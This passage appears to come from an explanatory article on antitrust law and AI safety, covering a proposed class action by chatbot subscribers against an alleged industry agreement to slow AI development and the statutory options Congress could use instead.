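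Official guidance does not stop private lawsuits. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have filed a proposed class action against the companies that make these products, arguing that the alleged agreement to slow AI development makes their subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers accept that development should slow for safety but object to the companies arranging it among themselves.

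A statute could avoid most of this conflict. If Congress required every frontier developer to complete the same tests or wait the same period before release, the companies would not need an agreement, and each could still compete on price and quality. If Congress preferred to exempt such agreements, it could limit the exemption to specified safety measures, require a public agency to approve each agreement and let smaller developers take part. It could also set an expiry date, so that the companies would have to justify any renewal.
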